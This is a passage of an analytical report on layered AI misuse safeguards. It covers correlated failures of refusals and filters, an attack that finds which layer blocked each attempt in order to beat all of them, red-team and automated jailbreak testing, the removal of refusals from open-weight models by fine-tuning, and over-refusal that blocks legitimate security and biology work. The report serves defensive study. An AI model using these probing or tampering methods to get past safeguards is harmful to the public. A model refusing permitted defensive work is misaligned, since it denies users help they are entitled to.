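If two layers each fail on 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, both will fail on 1% of attacks. Independent means that an attack that beats the first layer is no more likely than any other to beat the second. Usually such an attack is more likely to beat the second, and the combined failure rate can be several times higher than 1%.

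Let p be the share of attacks on which each layer fails, and r the correlation between the failures. The correlation is 0 when the failures are independent and 1 when the layers fail on exactly the same attacks. The share of attacks that beats both layers is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

Dividing this by p gives p + r(1 − p), the second layer's failure rate on attacks that got past the first. The table shows the results for p = 10%.

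| Correlation r | Attacks that beat both layers | Attacks past the first layer that the second stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 81% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

At r = 0.5, the second layer would stop 90% of attacks when tested alone, but it stops only 45% of those that get past the first layer.

A developer in this position can make the second layer stronger or make it fail on different attacks. If the layers have different failure rates p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes

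p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Halving the second layer's failure rate, from 10% to 5%, lowers the combined rate from 5.5% to about 3.8%. Halving the correlation between the layers' failures instead lowers the combined rate to about 3.3%, so in this example making the layers more different helps slightly more than making the second one stronger.

### Why layers fail together

Some attacks are hard for every layer. For example, if one attack in ten is of an unfamiliar kind that each layer misses 73% of the time, and each layer misses only 3% of the rest, then each layer fails on 10% of all attacks. Even if failures are independent within each kind of attack, two such layers both fail on 5.4% of attacks, almost the same as with a correlation of 0.5. A third layer with the same weakness would lower the rate only to 3.9%, whereas three fully independent layers would let through 0.1%.

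An attacker who discovers the unfamiliar kind of attack can stop using the others. Each attempt then has a 53% chance of beating both layers, so a combined failure rate measured on one mixture of attacks may be far too low for someone who uses only the most effective kind.

Layers can acquire the same weakness from shared training data. If a developer uses one collection of harmful examples to train both the model's refusals and a filter, neither is trained on the kinds of attack that the collection lacks. Layers can also learn the same labeling mistakes. The activation classifier that Cunningham and colleagues studied learned from another classifier's scores for the training examples, so it could have learned that classifier's mistakes too.

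Similar underlying models are another likely cause. Developers often build a filter from a smaller model in the same family as the one it protects. The two were probably trained on much of the same text, so a disguised request that gets past one may also get past the other.

The last cause is a gap in the written policy. If the policy allows something it should forbid, the model will answer and the filters will pass the answer, even though every layer is working as its developer intended. Training the layers separately does not prevent this.

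To compare different filters, Cunningham and colleagues ranked attempted jailbreaks by each filter's score and measured how similar the rankings were. The rankings from two filters made from language models of different sizes were more alike than the rankings from the larger one and the activation classifier. Combining the larger filter with the activation classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two language models, and used less compute. Because all three filters were trained on similar data, much of the benefit probably came from reading the model's internal state instead of its text.

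The researchers chose the weights for each combination using the same attacks they scored it on, which makes the combinations look slightly better than they are. This is a small problem, because equal weights did almost as well for the best pair. A larger limitation is that they compared filters only with other filters, and a filter and a model's refusals might overlap more or less than two filters do.

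### How to test for independence

Anthropic's first test of its Constitutional Classifiers does combine refusals with filters. As mentioned earlier, 86% of jailbreaks beat Claude's own training and 4.4% also beat the filters, so the filters' failure rate on attacks that had beaten the model was

P(filters fail | model fails) = 0.044 / 0.86 ≈ 5.1%

This low rate does not establish that the layers fail independently. If they did, the filters would also miss about 5.1% of the attacks that the model refused, and that rate can't be calculated from the two published figures. The value of r is about 0.09 if the filters would have stopped all the refused attacks, and about −0.85 if they would have missed them all. The second value would mean that each layer mostly caught what the other missed.

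A strong positive correlation between the model's failures and the filters' failures was impossible in this test, because the model failed on nearly everything and the filters failed on very little. The result is therefore weak evidence about a newer model that usually refuses attacks. GPT-6 Astra refused more than 90% of the attacks in every category of OpenAI's static test, so for Astra it matters a great deal whether the filters stop the attacks it doesn't refuse.

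OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers and from the measures it applies after a conversation, to make their failures less correlated. This should help with gaps in the training data, if the data really do differ, but it can't help with gaps in a policy that all the layers follow. OpenAI's system card explains the aim but reports no measured correlation, so separate training is a reasonable but unproven remedy.

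To test whether training the layers separately makes their failures less correlated, OpenAI could send the same attacks to the refusals and the filters and record whether each layer blocks them, even when another layer already has. If each layer failed on 100 of 1,000 attacks and the failures were independent, both would fail on about 10. If both failed on 55, the correlation would be 0.5. OpenAI would also need to run the test on a system whose layers were trained on the same data, since a low correlation might have a cause other than separate training.

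An output filter is right to pass a refusal, because a refusal contains nothing harmful. To learn what the filter would have done with a harmful answer, the tester needs a helpful-only version of the model to write one.

Strong layers also leave few failures to study. Astra failed on about 11 of roughly 400 high-risk biology prompts in the static test. If the filters missed three of those 11, the 95% confidence interval for their failure rate would run from about 6% to 61%, so the filters could be excellent or poor. A tester would do better to collect several hundred attacks that beat the model and send them all to the filters.

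### When an attacker can see which layer responded

A lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 combinations. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief can find the digits one at a time and needs at most 30 tries.

Layers of security can have the same flaw. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the chances that a random variation on an attack gets past each of three independent layers. An attacker who learns only that the whole attack failed needs on average

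1 / (p₁ × p₂ × p₃)

attempts. One who can see which layer stopped it, and can keep whatever worked against the others, needs about

1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + 1/p₃

With a 1% chance at each layer, that is a million attempts in the first case and 300 in the second. Real systems fall between the two, because a change that gets past one layer may make the attack easier for another to detect.

In *STACK*, McKenzie and colleagues attacked an open-source layered system that had stopped a conventional attack entirely. When they could see which layer had blocked each attempt, they obtained harmful answers to 71% of requests. The system used small open-weight models and did not copy any commercial product. But its filters could block up to 15% of harmless requests, far more than a company could impose on its customers, so the researchers had not made the defence artificially weak.

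The first lesson is to give the same reply, after the same delay, whichever layer stops a request. The drawback is that honest users like the hospital technician can't tell whether to reword a question or apply for more access. Hiding which layer acted is also hard to do completely, because a service that displays an answer while the model is writing it has already revealed that the request passed the input filter.

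McKenzie and colleagues also advise companies not to use publicly available models as their production filters, since an attacker can practise on a downloaded copy. Hiding the layers helps, but companies still need to strengthen them, because attacks the researchers developed on one system worked 33% of the time on another that they could not inspect.

The system had looked almost perfect because the conventional attack, which failed completely, was not designed to beat several layers. A developer needs testers who know how the whole system fits together and try to defeat all of it.

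### Tests of the complete Astra system

Astra has been through several tests with its safeguards switched on. One used BioTIER, a benchmark that SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes. Fifteen experts wrote its 542 prompts, which fall into three sets:

| Set | Prompts | Desired response |
|---|---|---|
| Most dangerous information | 249 | Refuse everyone |
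| Dual-use research | 149 | Refuse the public, allow verified researchers |
| Related harmless biology | 144 | Answer everyone |

Astra's system refused or blocked 82.9% of the requests SecureBio wanted it to refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. If SecureBio used the full benchmark, about 68 of the 398 restricted prompts got a substantive answer. The combined score doesn't show how dangerous those prompts were. All 68 might have been dual-use questions that a verified researcher could properly ask, or they might all have come from the most dangerous set, in which case the system answered 27% of that set.

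None of the prompts was a jailbreak, because SecureBio hasn't added those yet. The system with several layers answered one plain request in six, but in OpenAI's own test, Astra without any filters gave safe responses to 97% of dual-use biology requests and 99.8% of severe ones. Adding filters can't make a system refuse less, so the difference must come from the requests or the scoring. Part of it is probably that the two organisations disagree about what is dangerous. More layers enforcing OpenAI's policy will not stop answers that the policy permits.

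A full-system score also goes out of date quickly, because a provider can change the safeguards without releasing a new model. SecureBio found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of restricted prompts rose by almost 30% over three months, after Google introduced blocks at its API, with no loss of harmless answers. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused fewer restricted prompts than before, and Claude Opus 4.8's refusals barely changed.

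To test for jailbreaks, OpenAI gave four private red-teaming firms access to Astra with its safeguards. The firms were told which stage had blocked each attempt, the same kind of information that had helped the attackers in *STACK*. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. This is considerably better evidence of protection than the same result from attackers who don't get that feedback.

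However, this result depends on what counted as a qualifying jailbreak. An attack had to obtain help that OpenAI's policies forbid. OpenAI then checked how much the attack had damaged the model's abilities, so a jailbreak that produced forbidden but useless answers might not qualify. Four firms are also a small sample. If each had an independent 50% chance of finding a qualifying jailbreak, all four would fail about 6% of the time. OpenAI does not say how many hours the firms spent.

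OpenAI's own automated red-teaming found the new jailbreaks mentioned earlier. One measured part of this work used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, or more than eight days on 1,000 Nvidia A100 chips. That figure covers only the computing for the model under attack, not for the models attacking it. The attackers could also read Astra's chain of thought and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which outsiders cannot see.

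The figure covers the whole search, so it doesn't show how much effort it takes to find one jailbreak. The first might have appeared after 1,000 GPU-hours, or after 150,000, which would be more reassuring. The search also found its jailbreaks before the mitigations were added, so the effort needed to find another one afterwards would be more useful for judging today's system.

### From test results to a claim about harm

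A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm people could do with it, and an attack success rate does not measure that. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes cases that rely on a model's lack of dangerous abilities from cases that rely on the protections around those abilities. Because of Astra's hacking abilities, OpenAI needs the second kind of case for cybersecurity.

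*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such a case for an imaginary developer. It considers novice attackers who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show that its assistant increases the harm expected from these attackers by less than a chosen amount.

The developer first estimates the attacker's effort. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a paid red team tries to get the protected system to answer them. This produces a curve, E(r), which gives the extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. Constantly banning the testers would leave them little time to look for jailbreaks, so the developer estimates the delay from account bans separately and adds it.

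If an attacker would make Q requests a day without any safeguards, getting r answers from the protected system takes

t = r / Q + E(r)

days. Imagine a project that needs 60 answers at two a day, or 30 days in total. If the safeguards add one day per answer, it takes 90 days. Perhaps 40% of would-be attackers would persist for 30 days but only 5% for 90. The safeguards would then prevent seven eighths of the completed projects, even though every request eventually succeeds.

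If a universal jailbreak takes ten days to find and then works on everything, the project takes 40 days instead of 90, and far more people will finish. If somebody publishes the jailbreak, the delay almost disappears.

To turn time into harm, Clymer and colleagues use the formula

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after that long. Safeguards lower p(t) by slowing attackers down. The developer calculates the risk with the protected assistant and subtracts the risk if nobody released it, because some attackers would succeed without its help.

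Cunningham and colleagues give a few measurements of how long attackers took to find jailbreaks. Against Anthropic's older system of separate input and output filters, attackers found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The attackers reported that these took an average of 27 hours to find. Against the exchange classifier, they found only one, after 100 hours. A determined person could spend 100 hours in less than three working weeks. But these attackers were competing for rewards, and the times leave out everyone who found nothing, so a typical novice would probably need much longer.

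The argument also depends on how useful the leaked answers are. Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model would give). Small losses can add up over a long project. Disguises lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74% to 49% in the milder of the two cases mentioned earlier. If a project needed ten correct answers in a row, the chance of getting them all would fall from about 5% to less than 0.1%. The drop would be much smaller for an attacker who could check answers and ask again.

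The last element is response time. The hypothetical developer keeps testing after release, watches for jailbreaks that other people publish, and promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month. To check whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level, because novices still need time to carry out their projects.

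This argument works only for slow harms. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious damage, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. The argument therefore suits biological weapons much better than hacking, where Astra reached OpenAI's "Critical" level.

The numbers are also very uncertain. Nobody has good data on how many people would attempt such an attack or how long they would persist, so the developer has to rely on expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model. Its main advantage is that a critic can identify the estimate that seems wrong and calculate how much it matters.

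Outsiders can't yet do this for Astra. The published tests don't show how the number of answers attackers get changes with effort, and we can't work that out from BioTIER or the firms' lack of success. OpenAI used a fuller internal report when deciding to release the model, but the company withholds details that might help attackers.

### What refusal training adds to the other layers

Clymer and colleagues test refusals and filters together. This is enough to decide whether a whole system is safe to release, but not how much to invest in each part. To measure what refusal training contributes, a tester would have to run an ablation, an experiment that removes the refusal training and leaves everything else in place.

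The comparison needs four versions of the system. The next table fills in what Anthropic's first test provides, as attack success rates.

| Model | Without filters | With filters |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | Presumably near 100% | Not given |
| With refusal training | 86% | 4.4% |

The success rate of attacks on a helpful-only model with filters is missing. If the attacks stayed the same, it would be between 4.4% and 18.4%, because refusal training stopped 14% of the attacks and the filters might have caught none, some or all of those. Refusals may therefore have added no protection to this system, or they may have cut successful attacks to about a quarter of the number without them.

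Repeating the same attacks on a helpful-only model would probably undervalue refusals, because attackers wrote those prompts to get past the model as well as the filters. Against a helpful-only model, they could drop the parts meant to persuade the model and concentrate on the filters. Refusals may help by forcing attackers to add material that a filter can recognise. The experiment should therefore include a second round in which attackers know which system they face and can adapt to it.

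Some published work comes close to measuring what refusal training adds to the other layers. Cunningham and colleagues compared filters that protected different Claude models. To justify this, they cited the earlier paper on Constitutional Classifiers, which they say found that the whole system's robustness depends mainly on the filters. This suggests that refusals contributed little there. But the finding covers older models and a narrow range of weapons questions, and swapping one refusal-trained model for another is not the same as removing the training. SecureBio's results for Gemini come from the opposite change, since Google added blocks to a model that already refused some requests.

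Outside researchers usually can't measure the effect of each layer separately in commercial systems. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* acknowledges that the company's biosecurity benchmark could not separate the effect of classifiers from that of other parts of each provider's system.

Developers can measure how much protection refusal training adds to the other layers. OpenAI tests Astra's refusals without its monitors and tests the monitors on a separate collection of difficult examples, so the two sets of results cannot be combined. It also gave SecureBio a version of Astra without biology refusals, along with two protected versions. The missing test would put the production filters around that version and run the same attacks against it and the normal system. OpenAI would have to restrict the test to trusted people, because any attack that got past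 the filters would receive the model's full help.

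## What do refusals cost legitimate users?

Every layer that blocks harmful requests also blocks some legitimate ones, so testers measure how a system handles legitimate requests as well as how it resists attacks.

### Measuring over-refusal

*OR-Bench* (Cui and colleagues, 2024) defines over-refusal as withholding a helpful response even though a safe and plausible one exists, a definition several large developers share. Refusing to answer a question about Harry Potter's criminal history is a clear example. Refusing a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for is a borderline case, because a shoplifter could ask the same thing.

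*XSTest* (Röttger and colleagues, 2023), which set the pattern for later tests, contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. The researchers found that models often reacted to particular words instead of the meaning of the request. One version of Llama 2 dismissed a question about how to blow up a balloon as meaningless and did not answer it. OR-Bench, a later test, contains 80,000 automatically generated prompts in ten categories that look harmful but are harmless.

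Imagine a crude model that refuses anything containing "bomb" or "kill". It would refuse most violent requests and answer nearly every request for a birthday poem, so a test that used poems as its harmless half would rate it highly. But it would refuse a question about killing a frozen computer program as readily as one about killing a neighbour. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of their harmless lookalikes that it refuses. The crude model has

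H − F ≈ 0

while a model that got every request right would have H − F = 1.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a classifier labels each response to a harmless prompt as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the over-refusal rate is the share with either refusal label. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) similarly told its human raters to count an answer as a refusal if it sounded helpful but left out the core information, or dwelt on risks without addressing the request. The definition matters for models trained on safe completions, which may give a polite partial answer that is no use to the person asking.

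A cheaper way to detect refusals is to search responses for typical refusal phrases. OR-Bench's original detector recognised only English phrases. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), a study of small models in criminal-law work, had to compile French and German lists from the models' responses.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the six models tested score close to the maximum on the classic over-refusal suites, so a good score on these suites is weak evidence about harder cases.

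### One million requests

Harmful requests are rare, so wrongly refusing even a small share of legitimate requests can affect far more people than the attacks do. A hypothetical service might receive a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and refuse 99 of the harmful ones.

| False-refusal rate | Legitimate requests refused | Harmful requests refused | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
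| 1% | About 10,000 | 99 | 1 in 102 |
| 0.05% | About 500 | 99 | 1 in 6 |

The lower rate is about the share of real traffic that Anthropic's latest classifiers would have refused.

With a given model or filter, a developer can usually reduce false refusals only by letting more harmful requests through, so the two costs have to be compared. Let q be the probability that a request is harmful, D the damage from answering a harmful request, and C the cost of refusing a legitimate one. Refusing is the better choice, on average, when

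q × D > (1 − q) × C

If nothing distinguishes a request from the rest of this service's traffic, q is 1 in 10,000, and refusing makes sense only if D is at least about 10,000 times C. Serious help with a biological weapon easily meets that condition, but help with writing an insult doesn't.

A developer can also apply the strict boundary only where q is higher. Suppose that all 100 harmful requests are among 20,000 about biology and hacking. If the strict boundary covers only those 20,000, a 1% false-refusal rate stops about 200 legitimate requests instead of 10,000. Strict boundaries therefore suit narrow subjects where the possible harm is severe. OpenAI takes this approach with topic classifiers that pick out conversations about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity for closer checks.

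The drawback is that the remaining cost falls on the people who work in those subjects, and an average over all users hides it. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, models refused 12.2% of legitimate requests from a cyber-defence competition. If such requests made up 0.5% of a service's traffic and it refused no other legitimate ones, its overall false-refusal rate would be about 0.06%. That looks excellent, but defenders would lose one request in eight. (The models in that study, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so current rates may be quite different.)

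### Astra's biology scores

OpenAI's biology refusal test shows the trade-off in practice. The table below adds three models to the earlier comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, again without filters.

| Requests | What the score measures | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Safe response | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.985 |
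| Dual-use | Safe response | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 | 0.980 | 0.962 |
| Harmless | No over-refusal | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 | 0.964 | 0.958 |

Astra gave unsafe responses to 2 in 1,000 severe requests, down from 57 with GPT-5.6 Sol, but it refused harmless requests twice as often, at 22 in 1,000 compared with 11.

If the million hypothetical requests were all about biology and the same rates applied, Astra would give five or six fewer unsafe answers than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuse about 11,000 more harmless requests, or roughly 2,000 for each unsafe answer avoided. That tradeoff may well be worthwhile for biological weapons, but it would not be for most other subjects. Real traffic is probably easier than the test, so both differences would be smaller in practice.

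OpenAI calls the change in over-refusals slight and gives no confidence intervals for this table. If the test had 1,000 harmless prompts, chance could almost explain the difference between 11 refusals and 22. But GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna refused even more harmless requests than Astra, so the increase probably comes from something the three models share, such as their training.

The same system card describes Astra as a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 on two measures: how safely it handles harmful requests and how helpful it is on legitimate ones. This means Astra got better on at least one without getting worse on the other. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely to refuse harmless requests. That can be true despite the biology scores, because the general claim rests on a different set of requests, and a model can improve on average while getting worse in one subject.

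For example, suppose biology makes up 5% of the harmless requests in a general test. If over-refusal rises from 1.1% to 2.2% in biology and falls from 3% to 2% elsewhere, the overall rate falls from 2.9% to 2.0%. The measures also differ, because the biology row counts only over-refusals, while OpenAI's general assessment also considers excessive or judgemental caveats. A model that lectures people less could therefore score better on the general assessment even if it refused slightly more often. The choice of comparison model matters too, since Astra beats the older GPT-5.5 on all three rows of the biology table.

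The table doesn't show how often legitimate dual-use requests are refused, which may be the greatest harm to legitimate users. For dual-use requests, it records only whether the response was safe, and it counts every refusal as safe. Refusing to help a virologist with a legitimate experiment therefore raises Astra's score.

OpenAI's tests of Astra's biological knowledge give a rough idea of how much help legitimate users lose to refusals. In one, scientists with PhDs described laboratory procedures they had used and wrote questions about what had gone wrong. Astra scored 48.4%. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, to estimate the upper limit of the model's ability, the score rose to 63.5%, so Astra apparently withheld answers to about 15% of the questions. In a similar test on widely published procedures, the figure was about 4%. OpenAI may have intended some of these refusals,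 because it regards troubleshooting as one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to make a biological weapon, but a scientist whose experiment failed still has to find the answer elsewhere.

### The defenders' case

Security professionals make the most detailed complaints. In *The safety penalty*, an August article on Cisco Talos's blog, Bianco (2026) uses the title phrase for the friction created when protections meant for the general public obstruct legitimate security work. An analyst might ask a model to make disguised malicious code readable, or to explain a working exploit. If the model refuses, the analyst has to do the work by hand, and during an attack the delay can be harmful.

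Bianco's main example comes from the aftermath of the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. By Bianco's account, Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and the switch delayed its response. Hosting open-weight models is Hugging Face's business, and Bianco doubts that most organisations could have switched so quickly.

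Bianco argues that attackers don't have this problem because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse them. Defenders used to put up with refusals because the leading commercial models were much more capable, but open-weight models have since closed most of the gap in reasoning. Bianco recommends that security teams track how often their models refuse and either keep a fallback model ready or use one that doesn't refuse at all.

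The claim about attackers is overstated. In the attackers' logs that Talos itself published that month, some people spent a lot of time arguing with commercial models, and one had to switch models to get the work done. Refusals therefore delay some attackers too, but a defender dealing with a live attack may have less time to spare than an attacker choosing a target, so the same delay could still hurt the defender more.

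In November, the engineer behind ./techtipsy complained about a smaller case of this problem. The engineer had asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer had run into similar blocks before, when checking whether published exploits could be adapted against the company's own services.

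Anthropic offers verified access for such work, but the engineer objected to the identity check, the wait, the possibility of rejection and the loss of any exemption from data retention. The engineer turned to open-weight models hosted in the EU, including GLM 5.3, which confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the repair. This is one angry customer's account, but it shows how a refusal can push a legitimate user towards a service with fewer protections. Anthropic then loses the customer and can no longer monitor the work.

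Explaining who they are may not help users avoid these refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found that stating a legal authority made refusals more likely in criminal law, and it notes a similar finding about explicit authorisation in cybersecurity. In the Talos logs, by contrast, false claims of permission often worked, though the models and requests differ and the logs are a biased sample. One possible explanation is that some models treat a phrase such as "authorised penetration test" as a sign of permission, while others treat part of it as a warning sign.

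Developers respond that defenders and attackers use many of the same techniques. OpenAI accepts that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work and says it plans to reduce unnecessary refusals. It wants to make its safeguards more precise and widen access gradually, with stronger verification and accountability.

This is a reasonable answer for a security team that can plan ahead. It helps less when an organisation discovers in the middle of an attack that it needs approval, or when the engineer has one line to fix. The argument about open-weight models also depends on when it was made. Bianco wrote nine days before OpenAI released Astra, which is considerably better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws. If open-weight models cannot match Astra, restricting it denies a real advantage to attackers, but also to defenders who have only standard access.

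### What a block reveals

A refusal can also reveal information. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* (October 2026) points out that a safeguard meant to keep a model from helping attackers can also alert defenders that something is wrong. The company calls this guardrail-based vulnerability discovery. If a model works on most of a program but a safeguard blocks work on one file, that file may contain a vulnerability.

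Bayes' rule shows how strong the signal could be. Suppose that 5% of files contain a serious flaw, and that a safeguard blocks work on 30% of those files and 2% of the others. These numbers are invented. After a block, the odds that the file contains a flaw are

(0.05 / 0.95) × (0.30 / 0.02) ≈ 0.79

which is a probability of about 44%, up from 5%.

Defenders can use blocks to decide which files to examine first, but anyone else who can submit the code, as with open-source software, gets the same hint. A more precise safeguard would block fewer honest users but give attackers a stronger hint. If it blocked only 0.5% of the files without flaws, a blocked file would have a 76% chance of containing one.

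### Who bears the cost

The same restriction affects different people depending on where a developer puts it.

| Where the restriction is | Who bears the cost | What a mistake costs them | How they can get help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Users of every product built on it | Sometimes only part of the answer | Wait for a new version or use another model |
| Filter | Users of services that run the filter | Usually the whole answer | Ask the provider for an exemption, if it offers one |
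| Access rule | People without approval | All the restricted help | Apply, if they qualify |

If the restriction is in the model, a hospital technician who asks for the program that demonstrates the server's flaw will probably be refused in every product that uses the model. The model may still explain how to check for the flaw and repair it. The company that sells the product can try to loosen the restriction with a system prompt, but *XSTest* found that system prompts changed over-refusal inconsistently. Companies that build on a model therefore have to work within a restriction that somebody else chose, and their customers may blame them for it.

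If a filter enforces the restriction, the technician may lose the explanation along with the program. A filter can also interrupt an answer that it eventually allows, as OpenAI's activation classifiers do after a false alarm. But the provider can correct a filter between model releases and relax it for particular accounts, as OpenAI does for approved users.

An access rule is little trouble for approved users once they have joined, but everyone else loses the restricted help completely. Applying takes as long for someone who needs the help once as for someone who needs it every day. If an application takes five hours and each mistaken refusal wastes 20 minutes, applying saves time only after 15 refusals. A security team that has one in eight requests mistakenly refused reaches that point after about 120 requests, perhaps within a week, but an engineer who looks for flaws twice a year may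 never reach it.

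## What is left when users can change the model?

People who download an open-weight model can run it without filters, and no provider reviews their conversations or closes their accounts. Refusal training may therefore be the only protection that comes with the model, but users can also remove the refusals at little cost by training the model further or editing its weights.

The developer also cannot withdraw a model once users have their own copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models to show this. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because existing copies would have kept working.

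### Private copies, hosted copies and customer fine-tuning

How much protection is lost depends on who runs the model and who can change it. A person or company can run an open-weight model privately, or a hosting company can run it and sell access. The developer of a closed model can let customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples) without giving them the weights.

| Layer | Open weights, run privately | Open weights, run by a host | Closed model, fine-tuned by a customer |
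|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Present until someone removes it | Present unless the host removes it | Present, but the customer's training can weaken it |
| Filters | Only if the person running the model adds them | Only if the host adds them | Provider can keep its own |
| Human review and account enforcement | None from outside | Only if the host provides them | Provider can keep both |
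| Tiered authorisation | None from outside | Host can set tiers | Provider can choose who may fine-tune |
| Withdrawal of the model | Impossible | Host can stop its own service | Provider can stop all use |

An honest organisation that runs a model privately can rebuild much of the missing protection. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* cites advice from Britain's NCSC that, before connecting an agent to real data, companies should decide who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it. The six-person help-desk company could follow this advice, but an attacker has no reason to.

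A host can offer nearly as much protection as the developer of a closed model, as long as its customers cannot easily get the weights and run them elsewhere. The licence for Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, requires some hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. A developer could use such an agreement to demand filters. But the licence exempts internal use, so a company that runs K3 only for its own staff would not have to sign one.

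When customers fine-tune a model, the provider can inspect the training examples, test the resulting model, repair its refusals and keep its filters running. These checks are imperfect. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which harmful training data got past providers' moderation. Fine-tuning may also cause problems for activation classifiers, because it changes the internal state they read. Filters that read only text avoid this problem.

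### Refusals that resist further training

Customers can also weaken refusals by accident. The help-desk company might train its model on harmless old support tickets and end up with a model that refuses less. *RefusalGuard* (2026) proposes holding the internal structure behind refusals steady while the model learns its new task. Stronger preservation lowers the attack success rate, but beyond a certain point it makes the model worse at the task. The method protects a provider or an honest customer who chooses to use it, but it can't stop someone who controls the training and wants to remove the refusals.

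The developer has to build in resistance to tampering before releasing the weights. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, some accidental and some malicious. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. They counted only tampering that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth, because a model that complies with harmful requests but has lost much of its knowledge is not much use to an attacker.

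All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B with special defences, including one whose training, like DeepRefusal's, simulated the loss of the refusal mechanism. The most resistant of the five lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it answered only about 18% of the knowledge questions correctly, against 45% for the ordinary model. Another cut the damage done by harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but made no difference to the average under malicious tampering. That defence could still be useful to the help-desk company.

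The researchers also tried a much weaker attack, with less training and very little harmful data. After tuning, a defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but another's only from 0.56 to 0.41. The weaker attack is closer to what a customer might manage through a closed provider's fine-tuning service, where moderation removes most of the harmful examples. Built-in resistance may therefore be more useful there than in open-weight models.

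Most of these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with, so size alone does not seem to protect a model.

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make this laborious. Defenders often report that their methods withstand thousands of steps of hostile training (a step is one update to the model's internal numbers). When other researchers test these methods, even the best withstand only several hundred steps.

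### Removing knowledge from the training data

If refusals may disappear, the developer needs to know how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI tested this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and that the resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. A developer that cannot enforce any protections can only base its safety case on the model's lack of dangerous ability, as OpenAI did here.

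As models improve, a developer can make that case only by keeping some abilities out of the model. The main method is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it and an attacker cannot uncover it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. Their filter kept any document with fewer than two words from a list of technical terms and sent the rest to a small classifier. A stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more listed terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

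The researchers tested the models' knowledge of facts that are related to biological weapons but not dangerous in themselves. In the original multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also tested the models without showing the choices together. On this harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities did not decline.

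O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. Fine-tuning on harmless data, which quickly undid the added safeguards, did not restore the missing knowledge.

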